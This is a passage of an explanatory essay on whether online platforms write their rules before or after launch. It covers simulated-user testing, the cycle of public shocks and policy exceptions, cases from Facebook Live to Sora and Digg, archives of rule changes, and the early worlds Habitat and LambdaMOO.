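# Setting social media rules before or after launch: foresight, reaction and simulated users

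## What designers decide before launch and why small tests miss problems

An online platform is a service, such as a social network, forum or chat server, whose content and interactions come mostly from its users. Its builders have to decide what people can do there, and what they may not do, before anyone uses it. Many platforms launch with few rules and add more after something goes wrong. Researchers, companies and critics disagree about whether operators could do better. Since 2022, some researchers have proposed filling a planned platform with simulated users, which are software agents that post and reply, so that its designer can revise it before real people arrive.

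That proposal comes from *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022), which also reports interviews with 16 people who had designed or moderated online communities. Thirteen found it daunting to picture what success or failure would look like in a community that did not exist yet. One could not come up with any rules because they could not think of many hostile situations. Nine thought it ethically doubtful to release an untested design to real people, and one added that members who see the rules change constantly will take it as a sign of bad management. Three recalled times when they had written rules only after a disaster. One of them said that "all the rules are set in reaction to the dumpster fire", and by then the community had already split.

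The interviews describe the difficulty well but give little evidence of how common it is. There were only 16 participants, and they selected themselves by answering a call on social media and mailing lists for designers of such systems. Each received $50 for 90 to 120 minutes. Much of what they had run used someone else's software (Reddit communities, Slack channels, Discord servers, mailing lists), which is a different job from running Facebook. The counts come from a researcher's reading of open interviews, so a participant who never mentioned writing rules late may still have done it. Even if the sample were random, 3 people out of 16 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 46%. In their introduction, Park and colleagues write as though designers in general waited for damage before adding rules, but their results attribute that habit to only three participants.

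### Design, rules and moderation

When people talk about "the rules", they mix up three things an operator controls. *Design* is what the software lets people do and see, such as posting, following, replying and the order of the feed. A *rule* is a written statement of what users may or may not do. *Moderation* is the work of applying rules by removing, limiting, labelling or answering posts and accounts. To deal with insults from strangers, the operator could change the design so that only followers can reply, write a rule against insults, or pay someone to read the reported replies and take some of them down. The design change affects everybody at once and needs no judgement about particular cases, but it also stops friendly strangers from replying. The rule does little until somebody applies it, and the work of applying it grows with the number of posts.

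Defaults are design decisions, and they can have as much effect as any rule. In his Stanford lecture *Prototyping and Cold Start*, Bernstein, who co-wrote the simulacra paper, gives the example of Venmo, a payment app that made transactions public unless the user chose otherwise. Venmo removed the public feed after years of complaints.

Different people may make different design decisions. On Reddit, the company controls the software and the feed ranking, which determines which posts a user sees and in what order. The founder of a subreddit, one of the site's topic communities, writes its purpose and rules and decides how to moderate it. The 16 interviewees therefore struggled mostly with writing rules and planning moderation, within a design the company had already set.

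### Cold start and critical mass

Even an imaginative designer has trouble foreseeing problems, because an empty platform behaves differently from a full one, and at first the designer can only observe an empty one. Researchers call this period the *cold start*. The platform has too few users to be of much use to anyone, so few people join and it stays empty. *Critical mass* is the point at which enough people take part for the service to sustain itself. In *Groupware and Social Dynamics* (1994), Grudin observed that early users of workplace group software may well give up before the group reaches critical mass, even where everyone would have gained by staying.

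The usual remedy is to start narrow. *Prototyping Social Computing Systems*, a University of Washington lecture (Zhang, 2023), advises students to recruit a small group who already know each other rather than a larger, scattered one, because a handful of strangers will leave the site inactive. Facebook began with Harvard undergraduates. Founders also create activity themselves, as Reddit's did with many fake accounts.

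A dense circle of like-minded people gets a platform going, but it is also the group least likely to show the designer what will go wrong later. Park and colleagues point out that members of a tight-knit test group may not troll each other, that a uniform group will not post the range of things a public will, and that people who share norms don't need the rules spelled out. Bernstein, who teaches starting with a narrow group, concedes that many of Facebook's later outcomes were "fundamentally unknowable from a Harvard dormitory". He argues that responsibility should grow with the platform, so rapid trial and error is reasonable with a few thousand users who know they are part of an experiment, but much less reasonable afterwards.

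### The arithmetic of rare harm

Even a test group that behaved exactly like the eventual public would miss most rare harms, simply because it is small. Suppose that one post in 100,000 is seriously harmful, a credible threat for instance. Every figure here is illustrative. If each post carries the same probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others, then the chance that *n* posts contain at least one harmful post is

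1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term (1 − *p*) is the chance that a single post is harmless. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* posts are harmless, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one is harmful. A trial in which 50 people write 20 posts each yields 1,000 posts, so if *p* = 0.00001, the chance that any of them is harmful is about 1%. At the same rate, a service with 10 million posts a day would get about 100 harmful posts daily, or roughly one every 15 minutes.

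| Posts in the trial | Testers needed at 20 posts each | Chance of seeing at least one harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 15,000 | 95% |

A trial with no harmful posts also doesn't rule out many of them after launch. If an event never occurs in *n* tries, the usual 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 harmless posts, the rate of harmful posts could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 30,000 a day on the large service.

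The formula's assumptions mostly make small trials look better at finding problems than they are. The designer's friends are probably less likely than the public to threaten anyone, so *p* is lower for them. Harm also comes in clusters, because a harasser writes many messages and attracts imitators, and a trial without such a person misses the whole cluster. If one person in 1,000 is a persistent harasser, a random group of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one.

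The arithmetic applies only to discovering harms by watching users, so rare harms may still be foreseeable. A designer who has moderated a forum knows that threats will come and can write a rule against them without waiting for one to appear. Harms that nobody on the team has met, or that come from some peculiarity of the new design, are harder to foresee.

### Ways of testing without simulated users

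The easiest test is to ask friends or a few recruits to use an early version. Such tests involve few people, who may not resemble later users, and they are usually too short. Grudin points out that in an hour an observer can see much of how one person uses a graphics program, while group behaviour unfolds over days or weeks. He describes a research laboratory where more than ten people helped to test a tool for writing papers together. The testers found interface problems to fix, but several months later nobody was using the tool outside the tests. The study had measured whether people could use the tool, but had not revealed that they did not want to give up their own word processors.

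A designer can test an idea in conditions closer to ordinary life by building it on top of a service that people already use, which researchers call piggyback prototyping. In Bernstein's example, the inventor of a would-be rival to Twitter "posts" tweets into a group chat before writing any software and watches how the others react. *Revisiting Piggyback Prototyping* (Epstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed about 50 research systems of this kind, on hosts from Facebook to Slack. It found that the method produces more realistic behaviour with much less engineering and lets researchers study real relationships between users. But researchers can change only what the host allows, and they may violate participants' privacy. A group chat is also closed to outsiders, so it will not show a designer worried about abuse what happens when a stranger with a grudge can read and answer everything.

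An established company can test a feature on large numbers of strangers by releasing it in one country first. But each country has its own language, politics and law, and a feature that is harmless in one may cause harm in another where an election or ethnic conflict is under way. People in the test country also bear any harm the release uncovers, generally without having agreed to it.

Large platforms' most rigorous tool is the *A/B test*, in which random groups of users on a live service get different versions. Because the groups are random, a difference between them is good evidence of what the change did. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) used their own expert judgement to rate the main ways of experimenting on social media as high, medium or low on several criteria. They rated experiments run by platforms high on realism, control and scale,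 but low on isolation, because users in different groups affect each other. If half the users get a new share button, the other half will see what they share, which makes the button's effect harder to measure. Platforms also seldom tell users that they are part of a test.

New platforms face a more basic problem, because A/B tests need existing users. Park and colleagues note that only a few large platforms can run such tests, mostly for small changes after launch. *PolicySim* (2026) proposes simulating the effects of platform policies, because an A/B test has to expose real users to a policy to learn whether it harms them. Condom-Tibau and colleagues favour having outside researchers run experiments on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and modify feeds and moderation services. These researchers don't need the company's permission, but they still need a live network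 with people on it.

Companies can also ask staff to abuse the product on purpose by spamming, impersonating and harassing test accounts. This practice, often called red teaming, can find problems too rare to appear in a small test, because the testers cause the harm themselves. However, they can only try the abuses they think of, and their success does not show how often real users will do the same. Red teaming is also a poor way to find harms that arise without an attacker.

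Google Buzz caused a harm of that sort. Google launched the social network inside Gmail, its email service, in February 2010, after testing it on its own employees. According to the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Google did not adequately tell people who joined that the contacts they emailed most would become public by default. Thousands complained, and the exposed contacts included ex-spouses, patients, employers and competitors. TechRadar's *Google apologises for major Buzz issues* reported that Buzz's product manager, Todd Jackson, conceded that getting feedback from 20,000 employees "isn't quite the same" as releasing it to Gmail users.

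Twenty thousand testers is plenty by the formula above, and the exposure was not rare, since it came with the default. The test seems to have lacked people in the right situation, such as someone hiding from a former husband, or a therapist whose most frequent correspondents are patients. Google had a programme for trying products on employees' friends and families, but Jackson said that the company did not use it for Buzz, according to eWeek's *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says*. In the same article, Horowitz, a Google executive, said he would not have predicted the outcome. Princeton CITP's *Google Buzzkill* (2010), a commentary from the university's technology policy centre, called the problems glaringly obvious and said that a more diverse range of testers would probably have raised them.

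### Simulated users and the main views

Simulation is an attempt to get the scale and variety of a real community without recruiting real users. Its older form is the *agent-based model*, a computer model in which many agents follow rules set by the researcher (for example, pass on a post if two neighbours have done so) and the overall pattern comes from their interaction. Researchers have used such models to study echo chambers and the spread of information, but the agents typically do not write anything. A *large language model*, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given, can write posts. Given a community's purpose and rules and a *persona*, a short description of a person such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer", it will produce a post that such a person might write. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, argues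 that these models should know how people talk online because their training text includes social media. The models are also probabilistic, so the same instructions can produce different posts on different runs.

Park and colleagues used a model of this kind to populate planned subreddits. Later work is larger and aims to compare options. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) created 13,835 simulated users, each with its own profile, and tested three ways of getting people to see more verified news: adding more of it, moving it up the feed, and attaching a celebrity's name to it. Moving it up the feed looked the most promising. They propose the method as an early filter before expensive trials on people. On the scale that Condom-Tibau and colleagues use, simulation scores high on control and low on realism, roughly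 the reverse of posting from test accounts on a live platform.

Views on this depend on why people think platforms get into trouble. Some think rules have to follow use, because nobody knows what people will do with a service until they do it. Others think somebody usually foresees the failure, and the company launches anyway because delay would hurt it more than apologising later. People who build simulations think designers can find many of the problems before any real user gets hurt. Sceptics doubt that simulated users resemble real ones, or would respond to a rule change as they do, closely enough for anyone to rely on the results. Some people accept that simulations can reveal real problems but expect operators to ignore the results unless the law requires them to act.

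## How platform rules come to be written after incidents

Large companies also tend to write rules after a disaster, as some of Park and colleagues' interviewees did. In their 2016 conference paper *Public Platforms*, Ananny and Gillespie describe this habit as a cycle of shocks and exceptions. They use *shock* to mean a public incident that draws enough criticism to challenge how a platform works and pressure its owners to change their behavior.

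### The cycle of shocks and exceptions

The cycle starts with an incident. A hurricane or a terrorist attack may strike outside the platform, or something appalling, such as a beheading video, may appear on it. A journalist may reveal a practice that users did not know about, such as human editors helping to choose Facebook's "trending" stories. In each case the incident contradicts most users' idea of how the service works.

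The outcry that follows sometimes starts with the press, speaking on behalf of users, and sometimes with an aggrieved group that seeks a bigger audience until reporters notice. Commentators join in, often to make a general point they already wanted to make. Many outcries end there, perhaps with an apology. If critics press hard enough, the company makes an exception to its normal practice or changes its design or policy. A regulator may also step in, usually to negotiate. Then attention moves on until the next incident.

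Ananny and Gillespie's detailed example is the ride-hailing company Uber. In October 2012 Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's subway tunnels, and as demand rose, Uber's software raised fares, reportedly more than doubling many of them. Customers and journalists accused the company of price gouging, which New York law prohibits. Uber first defended the fares as a way to get more drivers onto the road. On 1 November it withdrew the increase, promised drivers double pay and gave up its own 20% cut, at a reported cost of $100,000. In July 2014 the state's attorney general announced an agreement to keep emergency fares below those of the three most expensive days in the previous two months. Uber applied the cap across the United States but not abroad. That December a gunman took hostages in a Sydney shop, and people leaving the area faced fares up to four times the usual level. Uber withdrew the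 increase, offered refunds and later apologised.

### Why the cycle governs badly

Sydney illustrates what Ananny and Gillespie dislike about the cycle. An outcry concentrates on one company and one incident, so the remedy tends to cover only that company in those circumstances, leaving the same problem unaddressed elsewhere. The anger also fades soon after the company responds. They suggest that the outcry may even release frustration that could otherwise have built support for lasting regulation.

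Each user sees a personalised version of a platform, so nobody can easily tell how many others have the same complaint, and outsiders can't inspect the software to check. Companies with experience of bad publicity know how to play an incident down, apologise, donate to a relevant cause or promise to do better.

The exceptions are also weak as rules. Companies usually adopt them voluntarily, face few consequences for ignoring them and can quietly drop them later. Ananny and Gillespie suspect that Uber analysed its past fares to find a cap it would rarely reach, though they offer no direct evidence. An exception can also strengthen the practice it limits, since anyone who argues that Uber should not raise fares in an emergency more or less concedes that it may do so at other times. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an emergency. When a blizzard threatened New York, Uber said it would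 apply the cap only if the authorities declared an emergency.

They see some value in outcries, because public anger shows what users believed they had been promised and sometimes gets results. They would like regulators to use it as the starting point for something more systematic, and they borrow an idea from American town planning, the "nexus study", in which a city must show how a development affects the public before charging the developer a proportionate fee. However, they argue from chosen examples and do not count how many outcries led to change and how many did not.

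Most of this also applies to social media, the source of many of their shorter examples, including Google Buzz, pro-anorexia collections on Pinterest and Instagram, and Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions. Secrecy and personalisation probably matter more for a feed than for a taxi fare. The idea of an exception fits less well. A cap on emergency fares stops applying when the emergency ends, whereas a social media company usually responds to an outcry with a permanent rule or software change that affects everybody in ordinary times. New York could also threaten Uber with its price-gouging law, while American law shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

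### Cases from 2016 to 2026

Facebook Live lets people broadcast video from their phones. Facebook gave it to public figures in the summer of 2015 and then to everyone in the United States with an iPhone or Android phone, according to *Introducing New Ways to Create, Share and Discover Live Video on Facebook* (Simo, 2016). This April 2016 company announcement introduced more features and described athletes, parents and hobbyists using the service. Some people later broadcast suicides and killings. In May 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, promised 3,000 more reviewers, which increased moderation but put no new limit on who could broadcast.

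On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook Live. *After New Zealand mosque attacks, Facebook changes its livestream policy* (Youn, 2019) reports that Facebook admitted its systems had failed to prevent the broadcast. In mid-May, *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research* (Rosen, 2019) announced a new restriction as "a direct result" of the review that followed. Anyone who broke Facebook's most serious policies even once would lose access to Live for a set period, such as 30 days. Previously, the National Observer reported, Facebook had taken down a first offender's post and blocked only repeat offenders.

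Facebook introduced the new rule two months after the Christchurch attack and two years after Zuckerberg promised more reviewers. A company spokeswoman said the rule would have kept the Christchurch attacker off Live. It would not have stopped an attacker who had never broken Facebook's rules before.

In late November 2021, a woman testing Horizon Worlds, a virtual-reality service where people meet as cartoon-like avatars, reported that a stranger had groped her avatar. Meta, Facebook's parent company, opened the service to adults in the United States and Canada on 9 December. Its first response to the report was that she should have used Safe Zone, an existing feature that stopped other people from touching or talking to a user who switched it on. On 4 February 2022 Meta announced Personal Boundary, which kept avatars about four feet apart and was on for everyone from the start. In March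 it let people adjust the setting, and by default friends could come closer.

The designers of Horizon Worlds had therefore anticipated harassment and provided a protection against it, but they expected victims to open a menu to use it while they were being harassed. The change in 2022 was to a default setting, as with Venmo's public payments. In 2016 the makers of QuiVr, a virtual-reality archery game, had already extended a similar protection after a player described a stranger groping her in the game. Horizon Worlds' maker changed its default only after an incident of its own five years later, much as Ananny and Gillespie would expect.

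OpenAI opened its Sora app, for making and sharing AI-generated videos, by invitation in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025. Users immediately made videos of famous cartoon characters, because OpenAI allowed this unless the characters' owners objected. On 3 October, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that owners would get more detailed control, closer to a system that required their permission first.

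Sora launched with a rule that users could put a living person in a video only if that person had recorded their own likeness and given permission. The rule did not cover historical figures, and some users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him and would let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same. Four days later, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards in a joint statement with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston, whose voice and likeness had appeared without his consent. OpenAI needed a new rule to deal with the King videos, whereas its existing rule already prohibited the Cranston videos but its software had failed to enforce it.

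Digg, a link-sharing site that was popular in the 2000s, reopened to the public in January 2026 as a rival to Reddit. Automated accounts arrived within hours. In March, chief executive Justin Mezzell announced that Digg was closing the service to rebuild it and laying off much of its staff. He wrote that the team had known about bots but had underestimated their scale, sophistication and speed. Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used outside detection services without solving the problem. Because it ranked posts by votes, it could not work without knowing which votes came from people. The incident led to no new rule because Digg already forbade the behaviour but had trouble detecting it.

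| Service | Opened | Operator's response | Time from opening | Time from the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Live | Early 2016 | Suspension from first offence, May 2019 | About 3 years | 2 months |
| Horizon Worlds | December 2021 | Distance between avatars by default, February 2022 | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Sora (characters) | September 2025 | More control for owners, October 2025 | 3 days | 3 days or less |
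| Sora (King) | September 2025 | Videos paused, October 2025 | 16 days | 16 days or less |
| Digg | January 2026 | Service closed, March 2026 | 2 months | 2 months |

The delays might be shorter because companies have learned to react faster, or because of who is complaining. The owners of film and cartoon characters have lawyers and a plausible claim for damages, whereas the woman testing Horizon Worlds was a single user. Five incidents, all of them well known, aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

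No single incident prompted the 2026 rules on AI-made content. Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, describes the platforms' policies. Meta made labels on AI-made advertisements compulsory from 1 June, and Google added a panel explaining how an advertisement was made on 9 July. LinkedIn introduced a button for reporting a post that "seems like AI slop" on 30 July. Two days later Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of short clips. YouTube had already closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under a policy against mass-produced videos, and in July it clarified which AI-assisted videos could still earn money. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-made images and sound. Reddit has no site-wide policy and leaves the matter to each subreddit's moderators.

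The article's title overstates how similar these measures are. The companies acted independently, and most restricted much less than it implies, since Meta's and Google's measures concern advertising and TikTok's is a label. The article also relies on the head of Billo, a marketplace that connects brands with human video makers and would benefit if platforms penalised videos made without them. The European Union's disclosure rules for AI-generated advertisements and deepfakes took effect on 2 August, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That deadline could explain the labels that Meta and Google introduced shortly before, but not Snapchat's decision to stop recommending some videos altogether, which probably owes more to the amount of such material and users' irritation with it.

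### How often written rules change

Cases like these cannot show how common the pattern is, because they leave out rules that companies changed without a scandal. Archives of old policies help with that. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, a research centre in Berlin, started the Platform Governance Archive in 2021 with the rulebooks of Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram. The institute's *Platform Governance Archive v2* describes the archive's expansion to 79 policies from 18 platforms, with daily checks for changes. The archive now also collects the policies of generative AI services.

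The archive records 252 substantial changes to the main user policies of three companies from 2007 to early 2021, with 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube. Facebook averaged about nine changes a year across its terms of service, community guidelines and privacy policy. *All Change No Fix*, a report by the campaign group Decode Democracy, gives a much higher rate, with 321 changes at nine platforms between August 2019 and January 2021. Facebook made 110 of them, or about six a month. The report includes changes to how the products operate as well as to written policies, and its period covers the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and an American presidential election.

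A stricter count gives a much lower rate. Karg's *Would it stay up?*, part of a website called Platform Rules on Hate, collects the hate speech rules of nine platforms from 2022 to 2026. Truth Social has no hate speech rule, so Karg uses its whole guidelines. He counts a new version only when a platform changes what the rule prohibits or allows. That leaves 29 versions, including each platform's first, so there were 20 changes, or about one per platform every two years. The site also has an AI model apply each version to the same test statements, so that readers can see when a rule change alters the verdict. Karg warns that the model can misread broad wording and that its verdicts are based only on the rule's text, so moderators may decide differently.

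Reddit's subreddits, each with its own rules written by volunteers, provide a much larger sample. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,225 subreddits from April 2018 to December 2023 using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A set of rules stayed unchanged for 378 days on average. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) recorded the rules of a group of subreddits every week or two for seven and a half months and found that moderators edited fewer than 0.93% of rules a week. Even at that upper limit, more than 60% of rules would go a full year without an edit if edits fell on rules at random.

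The edits can be small and specific. Over about a week one summer, the moderators of r/antiwork, a subreddit critical of employers, replaced "No politicians, no CEOs" with "No politicians, no employers, no landlords, no cops." The new wording suggests a dispute over who the rule covered, but the record does not include one.

### What comes before a change

Bad press is one thing that precedes policy changes at the big companies. A comparison of the 252 changes with about 19,500 news articles from 26 British and American outlets found that the more negative coverage a platform had received since its previous change, the more likely it was to change a policy again. Each one-unit rise in this running total of negative coverage went with a 6% higher chance of a change. The link was strongest in the first three months after the previous change. It was no stronger for articles about the company's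 policies than for negative articles in general, and it did not depend on how much money the company was making.

This supports the idea that companies respond to public pressure, but the pressure seems to build up over time, whereas Ananny and Gillespie emphasise single dramatic events. The comparison also doesn't account for what the changes said, so Facebook could have had a bad month over privacy and then updated its rules on spam. More coverage of regulatory action was associated with fewer policy changes, which is odd if companies simply give in to whoever is pressing them. *Scope Creep*, a review of eight platforms' hate speech policies by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free expression, identifies a wider set of pressures. It attributes the removal of broad categories of content to "monetary, reputational, and regulatory pressure".

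Growth seems to matter more on Reddit. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) studied archived rules from 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and 2023. They sorted the rules into 12 categories and estimated what made a subreddit adopt a kind of rule that another subreddit already had. Larger subreddits were more likely to adopt every kind of rule tested, whether or not they shared moderators, users or a topic with the other subreddit. Leibmann and colleagues also found that larger subreddits had more rules, with an average of 4.3 in those with fewer than ten posts and comments a day and 9.3 in the largest.

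Van Koevering and colleagues think that informal norms stop working as a community grows, so moderators have to write rules down. That may be right, but a larger subreddit also has more posts and so probably meets its first serious incident sooner. The archived pages contain rules and dates but not the quarrels that led to the rules, so this research can't separate rules that moderators wrote because they expected trouble from rules they wrote after it. Leibmann and colleagues say that moderators may add rules only after an incident, but they took this idea from earlier research and did not measure it.

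Van Koevering and colleagues also examined three events that affected the whole of Reddit, and only one, the planned redesign of the site in May 2018, set off a surge in rule-writing. The odds of a subreddit adopting a rule about politics rose roughly eightfold around that time. In June 2020, when Reddit banned a series of subreddits, the odds of copying another subreddit's hate speech rule fell to about a quarter of their usual level, though general rules on civility spread faster. The researchers attribute the fall to moderators having less need for their own rule once Reddit was enforcing one for everybody. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, perhaps the biggest shock of the three, subreddits were generally slower to adopt rules from each other.

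The paper describes the growth of rules as "irreversible", but its own figures don't really support this. Subreddits moved to a heavier type of rulebook 1,160 times and to a lighter one 796 times, so about two in five moves were towards lighter regulation. The paper also counts 4,717 large changes, including 2,691 in which at least half of the mix of rules changed between one archived copy and the next. But it had only 10,183 copies for 2,281 subreddits, fewer than five each on average over 12 years, so many small edits between two distant copies would look like one big rewrite. The AI model that sorted the rules also added some noise, as it agreed with the majority of human coders on only 67% of a test sample.

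New rules seem to please members for a while. Leibmann and colleagues studied 6,645 cases in which moderators added a rule, and compared what members wrote before and after about how the subreddit was run. The share of favourable comments, normally about 11%, rose by 0.6 percentage points, and the share of unfavourable ones, normally about 32%, fell by 0.8. Both effects disappeared after about six months. This resembles the fading attention in Ananny and Gillespie's cycle, on a much smaller scale. Some of the improvement might have happened without the rule, if moderators tend to add rules when members are most annoyed.

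### Famous failures and rules that worked

The cases above are familiar because journalists wrote about them, as they did about Twitter's sale of verification badges in 2022, so they are a poor sample of how operators write rules. Suppose an operator foresees 80 of 100 possible harms and writes rules that prevent them. Each of the other 20 causes a scandal, followed by a new rule. Someone who collects scandals will find 20 rules, all of them late, and may conclude that operators only ever react, even though 80 of the 100 rules came first. Whatever the real numbers, a collection of scandals leaves out the rules that prevented them. Ananny and Gillespie accept a similar point when they write that the outcries people notice are the ones too dramatic or too unexpected for the company to have anticipated.

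The absence of a scandal can also mislead, because a rule written in advance gets credit when nothing goes wrong, even if nothing would have gone wrong without it. Some incidents lead to no rule, as at Digg, and others never reach the press. Archives are incomplete too, because they keep better records of services that are popular and survive. *Federating Governance* (2026) studied how rules changed on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, after many people moved there from Twitter in late 2022. It could recover rules from all three comparison dates for only 60 servers. The servers that failed may have had the most trouble with their rules.

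Some rules written before launch last. When Wikipedia began in 2001, its founders adopted the principle that articles should be free of bias from Nupedia, an earlier encyclopedia project, and neutrality is still one of its core policies. Sora's consent rule for living people is a partial example. It failed to protect Cranston, but OpenAI kept the rule and tightened the software, whereas it had to change its approach to cartoon characters within days. Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, in July 2023 under its existing Instagram rules. An established company can reuse its own rules in this way, and a new one often copies another company's.

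Van Koevering and colleagues found that subreddits on similar topics also tend to adopt each other's basic rules, and that people who moderate several subreddits carry some kinds of rule between them. Between 2011 and 2013, 37% to 51% of the subreddits entering their data each year had almost no rules. By 2016, more of the subreddits entering the data had a set of rules on their first archived page, usually on civility or on what people could post. A founder who copies a rule against harassment adopts it before any incident in that subreddit, although probably after one somewhere else. The evidence that subreddits start with rules is limited, because the researchers date each subreddit from its first archived rules and not from its founding. An old subreddit first archived in 2018 would count as a new one that started with rules.

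The kinds of rule that founders copy also seem to last. In Van Koevering and colleagues' data, rules against harassment and off-topic posts were the most common and changed the least relative to their number. Rules about enforcement, such as when moderators may ban someone, changed the most. Moderators may find it easier to foresee what they want to forbid than how they will have to enforce it, which would fit what happened with Cranston and at Digg.

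Operators sometimes try out enforcement before relying on it. In 2026 Reddit tested Rules Hub, a tool that uses AI to apply a subreddit's rules automatically, with about 700 communities for a few months before offering it to more (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*). Moderators can preview its effects before switching it on, and choose whether it removes a post or sends it to a person to check. Like an A/B test, such a trial needs communities that already have members.

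## The view that rules have to follow use

Some people who have run online communities defend setting rules late. They argue that nobody can know what a group will do with a service until the group is using it, so an operator should start with few rules, watch closely and respond. On this view, the cycle of public shocks is partly how operators learn. The argument is older than social media. Two engineers made an early version of it in 1990 after running a small online world.

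### Habitat

Lucasfilm Games began building Habitat in 1985 for owners of the Commodore 64, a cheap home computer. Each player moved a cartoon figure through some 20,000 connected places, talked by typing, and earned and spent virtual money. *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, by two of its developers, Morningstar and Farmer (1990), explains how their plans for it went wrong. They had meant to design a world for 20,000 people, but were already struggling with about 50, all insiders willing to put up with problems. They spent weeks building a treasure hunt that they expected to last for days. One player worked out the key clue in 15 minutes and finished within eight hours, before many of the others had started. They told later designers, "Detailed central planning is impossible; don't even try."

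Their best-known example concerns vending machines. The developers let prices vary from one machine to another, and pawn machines bought goods back. By mistake, one vending machine sold dolls for 75 tokens when a pawn machine across town paid 100, and another sold crystal balls for 18,000 when the pawn machine paid 30,000. A few players carried dolls across town for hours until they could afford a crystal ball, then began trading those instead. Without limits on how much an avatar could carry, a player starting with the standard 2,000 tokens could afford a crystal ball after eight trips and would have more than 100,000 tokens after another four. The developers found out the next morning, when a daily report showed that the money supply had grown fivefold overnight. The two richest players insisted that they had earned the money fairly and at first refused to say how. They later spent much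 of it on treasure hunts for everyone else.

Habitat's players could also shoot each other and snatch things from each other's hands. The developers had included weapons because they thought conflict would make the world more interesting, and they had set very few rules. An avatar that died went back home with empty pockets. When one player started shooting people at random, others argued about whether this was a crime or part of the game, and a poll split 50–50. According to the 1990 paper, the staff compromised by allowing theft and shooting only outside the city limits. Players elected a sheriff, but for weeks nobody could decide what powers he should have. They voted on that too, but the test ended before the staff could act on the result.

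In *Recovering a Lost Document*, Farmer (2026) published notes he had written in 1988, much closer to the time, that give a different order of events. According to the notes, the staff stopped violence in the towns early in testing, without a vote, after finding that players were shooting people in their own homes. The poll came later, was about killing outside the towns, and led to no ban. If the notes are right, the staff alone made the rule that did most to make Habitat safe.

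Morningstar and Farmer did not think they could have used artificial players instead. They wrote that nobody could build an automaton that came close to "the complexity of a real human being", and that imitating a whole society was even further out of reach. This is directly relevant to the proposal to test platforms on simulated users, although they were writing about the technology of 1990, long before large language models. Some tests also don't require a convincing simulated human. A short program that compared every selling price with every pawn price would have found both mistakes in the vending machines, though it could not have predicted that half the players would enjoy a world with murder in it.

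### LambdaMOO

LambdaMOO was a text-only world that ran on a computer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and had more than 1,000 users. They typed commands to move between rooms and could program new objects. A few administrators, called wizards, could change anything and delete accounts. Late in 1992 the chief wizard, Pavel Curtis, announced that the wizards would stop settling quarrels and only carry out what the community decided, but the community had no procedure for making decisions.

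Julian Dibbell, a journalist and LambdaMOO user, described what happened next in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993). One night in March 1993 a user called Mr. Bungle used a "voodoo doll", a program that attributed actions to other people's characters, to make two of them appear to take part in violent sexual acts in front of a crowded room. One victim asked the wizards to delete his account, and as many as 50 users supported this. But LambdaMOO had few rules, and none against what he had done. About 30 people discussed the case online for nearly three hours without reaching a decision. That evening one wizard deleted the account on his own initiative.

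Curtis, who had been away, then created a system of petitions and ballots whose results bound the wizards. Within eight months users had voted on about a dozen measures and gained a command for ejecting disruptive guests and a form of arbitration in which judges could impose any punishment, including deletion. Mr. Bungle returned under another name, which only required a new internet account. A petition to delete him again collected 52 signatures but had not reached a ballot when Dibbell published his article.

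Shirky (2003), in *A Group is its Own Worst Enemy*, a talk to software developers, treated cases like these as a general pattern. He called groups "a run-time effect", meaning that their behaviour appears only once people are using the software, so a designer can't write it into the program. He thought a community's first crisis was its worst, because members have to agree both on a rule and on how to make rules, as LambdaMOO's users found. He advised letting the group define and defend what it values.

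### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for waiting runs as follows:

1. What people do on a platform depends on what other people there do, so a designer cannot work it out by studying users one at a time.
2. Some users look for gaps in the rules and exploit them.
3. Small differences at the start can grow into large differences later.
4. Detailed forecasts made before launch will therefore often be wrong, and operators do better to watch what happens and respond.

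Interaction matters more as a platform grows, because the number of possible pairs of users rises much faster than the number of users. Fifty people can form 1,225 pairs, while 5,000 people can form about 12.5 million, so a population 100 times larger has about 10,000 times as many pairs. Most of those pairs will never meet, but a designer can't know in advance which ones will.

Users also have an advantage in finding holes in the rules, since they need only one and the operator has to close them all. A large number of users can also spend many more hours searching than any design team. Morningstar, in an interview quoted in Dynamist Blog's *Learning from Habitat*, blamed unintended consequences on "naive people believing that there are no holes" in their rules. What happened in Habitat supports his view, though its developers had created the hole themselves by mispricing two items.

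The claim about small differences is harder to check from cases, because each community has only one history. For example, we can't observe what rules LambdaMOO would have ended up with without Mr. Bungle.

### The Music Lab experiment

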